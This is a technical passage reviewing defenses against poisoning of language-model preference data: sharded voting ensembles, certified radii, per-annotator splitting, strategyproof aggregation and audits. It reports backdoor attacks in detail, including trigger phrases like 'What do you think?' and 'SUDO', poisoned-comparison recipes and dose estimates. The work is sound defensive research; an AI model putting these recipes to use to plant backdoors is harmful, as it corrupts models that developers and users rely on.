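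The improvement comes from counting more precisely how many votes an attacker can gain. In an ordinary partition, the proof must allow for an attacker who picks only shards that currently vote for the winner. In this example, a changed comparison reaches a fixed group of four models. If one of them already votes for the losing response, the attacker can gain only three votes. The certificate adds up the votes the attacker could gain from the $q$ groups with the most to gain and checks whether the winner would still lead.

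With a very large $d$, every group would resemble the ensemble as a whole. At $p = 0.7$, an attacker could then gain only 70% of each group's votes, and the typical radius would rise from $0.2k$ to about $0.29k$. The radius would not rise if the vote were unanimous.

The measured gains were modest. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, which takes 1,600 models, 38% of the test images had a larger radius, by 1.2 changes on average. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed. The largest increase in the share of certified images was 4.77 points, on traffic signs, with 3,200 models. For language models, this would be worthwhile only if each additional member required almost no extra computation.

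### Running hundreds of models

Training many models need not take more computation than training one. Ghitu and Wicker used the same total number of training steps for their 20 policies as for their single one. They also trained and deployed their 500 tool-calling models in under two hours on one GPU. Each of these models was an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared base model, so they didn't have to store 500 full copies.

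Most of the added computation comes from running the ensemble. One request took 0.3 seconds with the base model and 150 seconds with the 500 members, which a single GPU ran one after another. Enough GPUs working in parallel could cut the delay back to 0.3 seconds, but the total computation would still be 500 times as large.

A second version put adapters only in the last three of the model's 16 layers. The first 13 layers are then identical for every member and need to run only once. This cuts the work from $500 \times 16 = 8{,}000$ layer computations to $13 + 500 \times 3 = 1{,}513$, a factor of 5.3. The measured speedup was up to 5.9, which reduced the delay to about 25 seconds. However, this version had the lower accuracy and smaller median radius reported earlier.

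Voting on phrases saves time when a developer certifies that a listed harmful text can't appear. Checking a 60-token text with 20 policies takes 1,200 prompts if they vote on one token at a time, but 240 if they vote on five-token phrases.

Reward models can be split into more shards than policies, because a separate single-layer scorer for each shard can sit on one frozen language model. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such a scorer has about 4,100 weights, so 500 of them add roughly 2 million. Scoring a response with all 500 takes barely longer than scoring it with one. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) reports that retraining a three-layer scorer on stored features from 10,000 annotations takes only a few minutes on a GPU server. At that rate, training 100 scorers on shards of that size would take hours. However, the frozen model's features may not capture distinctions that full fine-tuning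 would.

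## When poison reaches most of the shards

A small amount of poison can reach most of an ensemble. If an attacker's comparisons fall into 20 shards at random, 16 comparisons reach about 11 shards, and 100 reach nearly all 20. Ghitu and Wicker require a lead of at least $2r+1$ votes to certify a radius of $r$, so their 20-model vote can certify robustness to at most nine changes. The ensemble may still resist larger attacks, but only experiments can show how well.

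### Sixteen thousand poisoned comparisons

Ghitu and Wicker used an attack from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) for their test. The attack is meant to make a model mention a chosen brand, politician or topic whenever a prompt ends with "What do you think?" The attacker adds this trigger question to the prompt of a comparison and has a language model rewrite the preferred response to mention the target. Attack success is how often the poisoned model mentions the target on prompts with the trigger, minus how often a model trained on clean data does.

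Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of HH-RLHF, or roughly 16,000 of its 160,000 comparisons. They trained one DPO policy on the whole dataset and 20 more on separate shards, then had the 20 vote on each token. Each shard had about 8,000 comparisons, about 800 of them poisoned, so each of the 20 policies trained on the same proportion of poisoned data as the single policy. The table gives attack success at two sampling temperatures.

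| Model | Target | One model, 0.25 | 20 shards, 0.25 | One model, 0.8 | 20 shards, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Immigration | 9.1% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| OLMo-1B | Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 37.1% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 34.2% | 2.8% | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | Immigration | 1.3% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | Trump | 3.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
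| Gemma2-2B | Starbucks | 4.5% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 10.9% | 0.5% | 13.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 33.6% | 3.7% | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Trump | 26.8% | 1.4% | 32.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Starbucks | 8.9% | 0.3% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Tesla | 24.1% | 1.6% | 31.1% | 1.9% |

The ensemble lowered the attack's success rate in every row. Averaged over the 12 rows, the rate fell from 18.1% to 1.2% at the lower temperature and from 24.6% to 1.8% at the higher one. The drop from 40–48% to below 6% that Ghitu and Wicker emphasize comes from the attacks that worked best on a single model. The attack mostly failed on Gemma even without an ensemble.

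The few mentions that remain may not come from the trigger. At the higher temperature, the OLMo ensemble mentioned Tesla 5.7 percentage points more often than a clean model when the prompt contained the trigger. Without the trigger, its rate differed from the clean model's by 6.4 points.

The certificate can't explain why the attack failed. It covers only nine changed comparisons, and the attacker altered about 1,800 times that many. Under the worst-case shard assumption, all 20 members were lost.

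### Too few training steps

Each member trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. Every model trained on each of its comparisons about two or two and a half times, depending on whether batches held 64 or 80 comparisons. But nearly every batch contained some poison, so the single model took about 20 times as many steps on poisoned data as each member.

This difference could matter a great deal. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needed more poisoned documents when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor, however many poisoned items each step includes. They leave this hypothesis for further work, but if it is right, cutting the number of steps by a factor of 20 is itself a defense.

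Training settings affect this attack. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF and reached 58.9% success on Qwen1.5-4B with Tesla as the target. Ghitu and Wicker used the same base model and target and poisoned more than three times as much, but reached at most 31.1%.

If the protection comes mainly from undertraining, it may also make the ensembles' responses worse, because a member that has barely learned the backdoor may also have barely learned from the honest comparisons. There are no figures for the quality of those responses, so this can't be ruled out.

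### Votes that miss a majority

Voting suppresses behavior that each member shows only some of the time. Suppose the attack depends on one token, and each of 20 members independently votes for the attacker's token with probability $p$. The chance that it gets a majority is

$$\sum_{j=11}^{20}\binom{20}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{20-j},$$

which is 1.7% for $p = 0.3$, 41% for $p = 0.5$ and 95% for $p = 0.7$. In a real response the members may also mention Tesla in different places, which scatters their votes further.

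The formula shows that voting can also help the attacker. In this simplified case, an attack that works 70% of the time on each member works 95% of the time on the ensemble. In the test, attack success stayed below 50% on all of the single models, so the results provide little evidence about attacks strong enough to benefit from voting.

Fu and colleagues tried several triggers, and "What do you think?" was one of the weaker ones. With Tesla as the target and 3% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 5.6% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 64.8% on Qwen-1.5-14B. Replacing it with the word "SUDO" raised success to 96.6% and 99.4%. Triggers that don't fit the surrounding text tended to work better. Repeating the ensemble test with "SUDO" would be a much harder test of the defense.

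Voting also makes the output less random, because 20 votes usually produce the most likely token, while a single model sometimes picks an unlikely one. This probably accounts for only a small part of the drop, because reducing the single model's randomness by lowering its temperature from 0.8 to 0.25 cut average success by only 6.5 points.

### Poisoning overfitting

Wang and Feizi proposed another explanation, based on image classifiers. They use the term "poisoning overfitting" for cases where an attack becomes less successful as the training set shrinks, even though the poisoned share stays the same. They think a model with only a few poisoned examples memorizes them without learning a rule it applies to new inputs. They argue that without this effect, splitting would give no protection beyond the certificate, because every random shard contains about the same share of poison as the full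 dataset.

They tested this on ImageNet64, the same set of 1.28 million photographs they used to measure the drawbacks of splitting. They placed a black square in the center of some training images and relabeled those images as a single target class. The square was either 16 pixels wide, which is easy to learn, or a single pixel. Attack success is the share of test images with the square that the model assigned to the target class.

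| Poisoned images | Average per shard | Large square, one model | Large square, 16 shards | One pixel, one model | One pixel, 16 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 8 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 24 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 80 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 240 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

A vote of 16 models can certify at most eight changes, yet the ensemble almost completely stopped a single-pixel attack with 1,281 poisoned images. It offered little protection against the large square trigger once each shard contained about 24 poisoned images. The benefit of splitting therefore depends heavily on how easy the trigger is to learn.

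For the single pixel, the number of poisoned images in each shard predicts the result well. The attack succeeded 15.5% of the time with 1,281 poisoned images in three shards and 16.9% of the time with 3,843 in nine shards. Each shard had about 427 poisoned images in both cases, although the overall share of poisoned images was three times as high in the second. The pattern is weaker for the large square, where eight poisoned images per shard gave 56.9% success with four shards and 83.5% with 16.

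These results don't establish the cause of the pattern. Each model made 20 passes through its data, so a member with a sixteenth of the images also took about a sixteenth as many steps. The members were also narrower networks. Undertraining could therefore produce much of what looks like poisoning overfitting.

Some evidence from preference data fits the memorization account. In the DPO experiments of *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the preference that models learned from poisoned pairs carried over only partly to the text they generated for new prompts. But these experiments used single models trained on a full dataset, so they don't show what happens when the dataset shrinks.

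### Runs that would separate the explanations

A few additional runs on the same poisoned dataset would show how much each effect contributes.

| Run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Each shard model tested alone after 250 steps | How much of the drop occurs before any vote |
| One model trained on all the data for 250 steps | Whether short training stops the attack without splitting |
| One shard model trained for 1,000 and 5,000 steps | Whether longer training restores the backdoor |
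| 20 models trained on all the data for 5,000 steps with different seeds, then a vote | What voting removes when every member sees all the poison |
| The single model, always choosing its likeliest token | What reducing randomness contributes |

A shard model has probably memorized its poisoned comparisons if, after 5,000 training steps, it fits them but does not respond to the trigger on new prompts, while a full-data model trained for the same number of steps does. The results for every run should also include the quality of responses to ordinary prompts, because otherwise a model that learned almost nothing would appear well defended.

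### How much poison each shard needs

Suppose a backdoor takes hold once a training set contains about $m$ poisoned items, whatever the size of the set. A single model then falls to $m$ items. To control a majority of $k$ shard models, an attacker who can choose the shards needs

$$m\left(\left\lfloor \frac{k}{2}\right\rfloor + 1\right)$$

items. An attacker whose items land at random needs about $mk$, because the typical shard must reach $m$. With 20 shards the cost rises 11-fold or 20-fold, so a secret hash key, which prevents the attacker from choosing shards, is worth nearly another factor of two. These figures are approximate. In a vote on tokens, honest members may split their votes among several wordings, and fewer than 11 captured members could then win.

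Souly and colleagues provide the best-known estimate of $m$, but for ordinary text rather than comparisons. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger from 250 of these documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

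If the same numbers held for each of 20 shards, an attacker who could choose which shards to poison would need $11 \times 250 = 2{,}750$ documents, and one who couldn't would need about 5,000. Spreading 2,000 documents evenly would put 100 in each shard, the number that failed, even though 2,000 is eight times what it takes to compromise a single model. This calculation resembles Hammoudeh and Lowd's weighted certificate, but $m$ here was measured in particular attacks and is not a proven minimum.

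A constant $m$ is the best case for splitting. Suppose instead that the required number grows with the size of the training set as $n^{\alpha}$. For an attacker who can choose the shards, splitting multiplies the cost by

$$\frac{\lfloor k/2\rfloor + 1}{k^{\alpha}},$$

and for random placement by about $k^{1-\alpha}$. The table gives the multiples for 20 shards.

| Poison needed by one model | Attacker chooses shards | Random placement |
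|---|---|---|
| The same number at any size ($\alpha = 0$) | 11 | 20 |
| Grows with the square root of the size ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| A fixed share of the data ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.55 | 1 |

In the last row, an attacker who can choose the shards needs less poisoned data after splitting. The attacker needs the same share of poison as before, but in only 11 of the 20 shards.

#### Why 250 may not apply to comparisons

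The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the finding applies only to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior. The study also included supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to preference training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

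In that experiment, however, the clean data grew only by adding harmless instructions, and the number of honest refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples. A larger preference dataset usually also contains more honest comparisons about harmful requests, which might counteract the poison. A small shard would contain fewer of these comparisons, so the attacker might need less poison there than in the full dataset.

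DPO also differs from the two methods the study tested, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Those directly raise the probability of the attacker's text, while DPO raises it only relative to another response. Each of Ghitu and Wicker's shards held roughly 800 poisoned comparisons, more than three times the study's 250, yet the ensembles mostly resisted. Either that attack needs more poisoned comparisons to work within 250 training steps, or many members learned it but never outvoted the rest.

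Fu and colleagues come closest to measuring the dose for comparisons. They varied the poisoned share of HH-RLHF from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly linearly with the share. They kept the dataset the same size, so the number of poisoned comparisons rose too, and we can't tell from the results which of the two mattered. A more informative experiment would keep 800 poisoned comparisons and vary the number of clean ones from 8,000 to 160,000, with the number of training steps held constant.

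### Poison in ordinary-looking data

Splitting the data may do little against poison that is a faint signal spread across a large share of it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind for supervised fine-tuning. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it give concise answers to general instructions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable approval of it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers, but "student" models trained on them often named the target when asked for their favorite country or president.

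The attack worked even when the teacher and student came from different companies. It also worked against 11 defenses that filter or rewrite training data, although some weakened it. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of tests after training on the poisoned data with a random tenth removed. The rate was still 64% when Draganov and colleagues had another model filter the data after telling it exactly how the attack worked, and 60% when a model paraphrased every answer.

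None of the 11 defenses was partitioned training, but one experiment suggests how it would fare. The attack was about as effective with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Its success tracked the poisoned share, contrary to what Souly and colleagues found for simple triggers. This corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ in the table. Random shards would all have the same poisoned share, so their models would probably learn the same preference and vote for it.

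The main tests used entirely poisoned datasets, and a version with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000. That is far more poison than any certificate discussed here covers, but a developer who buys a whole dataset from one supplier might still face it.

Preference data may carry similar signals. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues that subsets of ordinary preference data can give a model hidden preferences or a different persona.

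### Consensus among separate sources

Narang and colleagues divide the data by source instead of at random. They fine-tune one teacher on each supplier's dataset, combine the teachers' predictions to write new answers to all the training prompts, and train a fresh student on those answers. The method assumes that more suppliers teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted behavior.

Their simplest rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. A second rule compares the teachers with the base model they all started from. It changes a token's probability only if every teacher moved it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of those changes. Suppose the base model gives the word "panda" a probability of 2%. If one teacher raises it to 30% and another leaves it at 2%, the second rule keeps it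 at 2% before rescaling.

One experiment tested this on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. One dataset contained number sequences written by a model told to like pandas, and the other came from a model told to like eagles. Both also taught the student to end its answers with a joke. With the second rule, the student added the joke marker to 86.2% of its answers, and its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's.

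A random split of the two combined datasets would probably have failed here, because both teachers would have trained on panda and eagle sequences. Each would probably have learned some preference for both animals, and the rule would have kept whatever preference they shared.

In a more practical test, four teachers learned to classify requests to a voice assistant, and one, two or three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students classified 86.4–87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad advice in 2 to 4 of 80 test responses. Because the rule required unanimity, a single teacher that hadn't learned the bad advice could block it, even when the other three had. Under a looser rule requiring only three of the four teachers to agree, bad advice appeared in 1, 13 and 36 of the 80 responses with one, two and three bad teachers.

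These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on datasets the researchers built, so they don't show that real suppliers differ enough for the method to work. The method has no certificate, and Narang and colleagues didn't test suppliers who adapt their data to the combination rule. They also warn that one attacker posing as several suppliers can create the agreement the method treats as evidence.

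## Splitting by annotator and the problem of honest minorities

An attacker often works through an annotator account, and one account can submit thousands of comparisons, so a certificate that covers nine changed comparisons offers little protection. The developer can get a more useful guarantee by putting all of each annotator's comparisons in one shard, so that the certificate covers a number of annotators instead of a number of comparisons.

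### Forty annotators in 20 shards

Suppose 40 annotators, one of them hostile, label 2,000 comparisons each, and the developer divides the 80,000 comparisons into 20 shards. An attack of this size is realistic, since Baumgärtner and colleagues also used 2,000 poisoned comparisons against HH-RLHF, or 4.6% of the preference data. The table compares two ways of dividing the comparisons, with ties counting against the winner.

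| | Comparisons assigned at random | Each annotator kept in one shard |
|---|---|---|
| Shards with hostile comparisons | 20 | 1 |
| Hostile share of those shards | about 2.5% | 50% |
| Largest possible certified radius | 9 comparisons | 9 annotators (18,000 comparisons) |

With random assignment, every shard gets about 100 hostile comparisons, so under the worst-case shard assumption the whole ensemble counts as compromised. Keeping each annotator's comparisons together confines the hostile ones to one shard and leaves the other 19 clean. The guarantee also holds against someone who alters nine comparisons in the stored data, because those comparisons belong to at most nine annotators and so affect at most nine shards.

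The disadvantage is that honest members disagree more. Suppose 28 of the annotators prefer response A and 12 prefer response B. Under random assignment, about 70% of the labels in every shard favor A, so the vote is probably close to unanimous. If each shard instead contains two annotators' labels, about ten shards have two people who prefer A, two have two who prefer B, and the rest are mixed. If the mixed shards divide evenly, the vote is about 14–6 and the radius is 3. This is still a much stronger guarantee than the nine comparisons under random assignment, because three annotators can together alter 6,000 comparisons.

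Hashing account names works poorly with so few annotators, since it would leave two or three of the 20 shards empty on average. If the attacker can corrupt annotators but can't add or remove any, the developer can assign two annotators to each shard.

In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) grouped users for federated learning, in which users' devices train a model without sending their data to a server. They assign each user to a group by hashing the user's ID, which can't change after registration, then train one model per group and take a majority vote. They point out that certificates counting training examples fail here because one malicious user can alter any number of their own examples. In a test on handwritten digits with 1,000 users, 500 groups and 100 malicious users, their certificates guaranteed at least 81% accuracy whatever the attackers did. Digits have clear right answers,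 so votes on preferences will usually be closer.

#### Fake accounts and dishonest contractors

These counts assume that the attacker can't create many accounts. Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones, and an annotation platform with open registration has the same weakness. An attacker who spread 2,000 comparisons over 11 accounts in different shards could reach a majority of the ensemble. Identity checks make this harder, but the certificate can't detect that 11 accounts belong to one person.

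Annotators may also share an employer. Suppose five contractors supply eight annotators each, and the developer divides the annotators among 20 shards. If each contractor's annotators fill four separate shards, a vote that would otherwise be unanimous withstands two dishonest contractors, because they can corrupt only eight members and the other 12 still form a majority. If the developer scatters the annotators instead, one contractor can reach eight shards and two can reach 16, so the vote withstands only one dishonest contractor.

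A similar problem arises when annotators in different shards work on the same example. Rando and Tramèr attacked a procedure in which one annotator both chose the prompt and ranked the responses, and they suggest giving these jobs to different people. If those people belong to different shards, a hostile prompt writer can put a trigger into many other annotators' data, so the prompt writer and the ranker should be in the same shard.

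### Annotators who lie to get their way

Some annotators may lie because they want the model to reflect their own tastes. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. In their results, $k$ is the number of annotators and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each.

One of their examples shows why averaging the labelers' rewards is not strategyproof. Response A scores ½ on each of two features, and response B scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. Ann values only the first feature and Ben values only the second. If both report honestly, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's ¾. If Ann claims to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's reported total falls to ½ and B wins, which raises Ann's true reward from ½ to ¾.

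A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labelers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and an eleventh gives the maximum weight, 10, to exclamation marks, which nobody values. A response full of exclamation marks can then beat an accurate one, and the eleventh labeler gains if that response also contains a little of something they like. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that one liar can ruin the policy, but with $k$ labelers, their example gives each honest one a preference only $1/(k-1)$ as strong as the maximum. One liar would have less influence if the honest labelers had stronger preferences.

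Removing the incentive to lie can also make the policy much worse. For any strategyproof method, there are cases in which the policy achieves at most about $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, where $k$ is the number of labelers (2.5% with 40 labelers). The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a deterministic voting rule with three or more possible outcomes can be strategyproof only if one voter always decides the outcome. Suppose this dictator values response A at 1 and response B at just under 1, while everyone else values B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The dictator chooses A, which gives the group a total reward of about 1, while B would have given it almost $k$. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two fixed responses, where nobody gains by voting against the one they prefer.

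#### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues make further assumptions and accept that labelers have a small incentive to lie. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of the reward coefficients from each labeler's comparisons and takes the median of each coefficient across labelers. It draws a region around each estimate that probably contains the coefficients behind that labeler's reports, then chooses the policy with the highest reward under the least favorable median these regions allow.

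The algorithm assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that labelers can't change the prompts or responses, and that a liar labels consistently, as someone with different weights would.

The proof also assumes that policies can adjust each feature independently, so the best policy depends only on whether each median coefficient is positive or negative. A labeler who wants more of a feature therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median is positive, the labeler already gets the desired result, and if it is negative, raising a coefficient that is already positive doesn't change the median. Independence is doubtful for text, because features such as length and detail tend to rise and fall together.

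In full, the limit on what labeler $i$ can gain by lying, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ measures how well the labeler's comparisons cover all the policies that training could produce. The bound on how far the policy falls short of the best average reward is

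$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy only, for the labeler whose data covers it worst. This bound applies whether labelers are honest or follow a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do.

More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 40 labelers to 160 roughly halves the first term, but each labeler must then supply about 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. The extra factor of $k$ remains even when all labelers have identical tastes. No experiments show how loose these bounds are.

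Neither bound covers a saboteur, who may choose each label separately, write poisoned text or plant a trigger. A vote certificate covers all these attacks as long as they reach few enough shards. But it doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since an annotator may still be able to change the outcome of close votes.

### Honest dissent and hostile dissent

The first term of the second bound depends on a lemma that the median of the labelers' coefficients approaches their mean as more labelers join. The lemma is false when a minority has strong tastes that differ from the majority's. Suppose 70% of labelers give dark humor a coefficient of +1 and 30% give it −4. The mean is −0.5, so the group as a whole is better off without dark humor. But the median stays at +1 no matter how many labelers join, so the policy will use as much dark humor as it can. The convergence result therefore needs a further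 assumption, such as symmetric tastes.

This is also the main objection to using medians and votes as a defense. An output with a radius of 6 stays the same whatever any six shards contain, even if they contain the honest work of people who disagree with everyone else. The aggregation rule uses only the data, so it cannot distinguish an honest group from a hostile one that submits exactly the same comparisons.

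Person-level shards can make this worse in one respect, by also discarding a minority's knowledge. Suppose six of the 40 annotators work in Welsh, each in a different shard. Random assignment would give every shard some Welsh comparisons. With person-level shards, 14 members have none, and they score Welsh responses based on what they learned from other comparisons. If those 14 favor the worse response by 10 to 4, the six members trained on Welsh comparisons can only tie the vote, even though no annotator preferred the worse response.

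Other methods that reward agreement face the same objection. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates each annotator's reliability and gives more weight to labels with high consensus. This should reduce the effect of careless work, but an annotator who consistently holds a minority view may also look unreliable. COBRA (Haider et al., 2025) also relies on consensus, deriving its reward from cohorts of annotators.

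How serious the objection is depends on what the annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' own judgment on their behalf. Dissent is then usually a mistake, and a median that removes it does no harm.
- **Evidence:** annotators supply independent evidence about some fact. A few dissenters may be the only ones who know the answer, so discarding them can make the model less accurate.
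- **Authority:** annotators have a right to help decide how the model behaves, for example as representatives of the public. Discarding a third of them then needs a justification beyond security.

The paper recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable procedure for each. For instance, a developer could use a median to judge whether an answer follows the instructions and a different rule to judge whether a joke is offensive.

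### Giving a minority some weight

A developer who knows which groups disagree can train a separate ensemble for each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes several recent reward models fitted to individual annotators or subpopulations. Each ensemble reflects its group's preferences, but attackers need fewer annotators to control it. If the 12 annotators who preferred response B get one shard each, even a unanimous vote withstands only five hostile annotators, compared with nine for the full ensemble. The developer also has to verify who belongs to each group, or attackers can join it. An ensemble controlled by attackers would at least affect only the users it serves.

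Another option is to maximize the reward of the worst-off labeler, as the earlier method MaxMin-RLHF does. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a liar can exploit this rule as well. Suppose that in their earlier example with responses A and B, Ben now values both features equally, with a weight of ½ each. A gives both labelers ½, while B gives Ann ¾ and Ben only 3/8, so the rule picks A. If Ann again claims to dislike the second feature, A appears to be worth nothing to her. The rule then switches to B, and Ben's actual reward falls from ½ to 3/8.

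A limited veto protects minorities without averaging the models' scores. Suppose the system blocks any response that at least four of 20 shard models reject. Three poisoned models can't block a response that all the clean models accept. If six clean models reject a response, an attacker has to poison three of them to get it through. But an honest group whose data fills only three shards can't block anything on its own. Lowering the threshold to three would give that group a veto, but it would also let three poisoned models block any response.

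Outside information can separate the two cases. The developer can have trusted experts check some of the disputed comparisons and then give more weight to annotators whose answers the experts confirm.

### When most of the feedback on one subject is hostile

Sometimes a defense needs outside information. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) study evaluators who are honest about most subjects and dishonest about a few. A system repeatedly chooses an action, such as a response, and learns only from the evaluators' scores. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that if most evaluators are hostile on some subject, no method that uses the scores alone can reliably learn the right choice on that subject.

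The argument compares two situations that produce the same scores. Suppose ten evaluators judge responses A and B. Two score A higher, two score B higher and six score them equally. The two who favor A may be honest and the other eight hostile, or the two who favor B may be the only honest ones. No median, vote or other calculation on these scores can show which situation holds, and so which response is better. The proof as printed doesn't quite work, because all its hostile evaluators give the same report, and in one of its two situations all ten evaluators agree. Dividing the hostile reports as in this example repairs it.

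Over $T$ decisions, the total loss in the worse of the two situations is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\Delta\,\mu\,T,$$

where $\mu$ is the share of decisions on the disputed subject and $\Delta$ is the difference in true reward between the two choices. The loss per decision on that subject therefore never shrinks, however much feedback the system collects.

#### Poison aimed at a narrow subject

The result applies to preference poisoning because a small group of annotators can be a majority of those who cover a narrow subject. Suppose only five of the 40 annotators, each assigned to a different shard, have compared responses about a particular drug, and three of the five are hostile. Those three make up 7.5% of all annotators but 60% of those who covered the drug.

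The vote then depends on the 15 shard models with no comparisons about the drug. If they abstain, the hostile side wins 3–2. If they all pick the right answer because of their pretraining, the right answer wins 17–3, with a radius of 6. In the second case, the protection comes from the base model's general knowledge. A 3–2 vote has a radius of zero and so comes with no guarantee, which is why the impossibility result doesn't contradict the certificate.

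#### What audits can add

Ghasemi and Crowley solve this with a small number of audits, in which the system learns whether its chosen action was good. Their algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, gives each evaluator a trust score that varies by subject, and only audits change how it calculates those scores. It weights all other feedback by trust. The audits allow it to rely on an evaluator's feedback about arithmetic while ignoring the same person's feedback about politics.

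A simulation tested CESA-LinUCB with ten evaluators. Two were honest, three told the truth in half of all contexts and reversed it in the other half, and five gave every action a top score. CESA-LinUCB found good actions when it audited about 5% of decisions, but failed to learn whom to trust when it audited less than about 1%. An algorithm that used the median score did worse than one that used the mean, probably because five top scores out of ten keep the median almost constant, while the mean still responds to the other evaluators. The five who gave only top scores would be much less of a problem if evaluators compared actions instead of scoring them, since someone who likes everything equally gives no consistent preference. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the value of audits than for how medians perform on preference data.

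Random audits, like the random relabeling that Zhang and colleagues proposed, would check very few comparisons on a rare subject. A developer could instead focus audits on prompts with narrow votes and on subjects that only a few annotators have covered. Those subjects matter because if all of a subject's annotators are hostile, there may be no disagreement to detect.

The experts who perform the audits must be trustworthy, since Ghasemi and Crowley's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who corrupts the audits. Audits also require questions that have a right answer. An expert can establish that a recommended dose is dangerous, but when annotators disagree about whether a joke is offensive, the developer still has to decide whose judgment should count.

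## Comparing the guarantee with methods that train on all the data

Splitting the data usually makes each model less accurate, so a developer should know what can be proved without splitting. Several defenses train one model on all the comparisons and still have proven guarantees. These guarantees bound different quantities, assume different attackers and apply to different models.

Suppose a dataset has 160,000 comparisons and an attacker flips 1% of them, or 1,600. *SAFER* (2025) cites a finding by Pathmanathan and colleagues that poisoning half that share, 0.5%, can plant a backdoor through DPO. A vote over 20 shards can certify at most nine changes if ties count against the winner. Certifying 1,600 changes takes a unanimous vote over 3,201 shards of about 50 comparisons each, as the $1/(2n)$ limit implies.

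### Limiting the average loss of reward

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker can inspect the dataset and then alter a share $\varepsilon$ of it in any way, including the labels and the features of the responses. They bound the policy's shortfall, meaning how much less reward it earns on average than the best policy.

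Their method first fits the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N} \; \sum_{i \in S} \log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

The method alternates between fitting the model and discarding the fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit worst. It then trains the policy with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also tolerates corrupted data.

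The strongest result assumes uniform coverage, meaning that the features of paired responses differ substantially in every direction. A number $\xi$ measures the variation in the least covered direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^3+\sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\;\varepsilon\; e^{\,2L+\sqrt{\ln(1/(2\delta\varepsilon))}}\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $d$ is the number of features and $L$ is the greatest length of a feature vector. Treating a whole response as one step gives $H = 1$.

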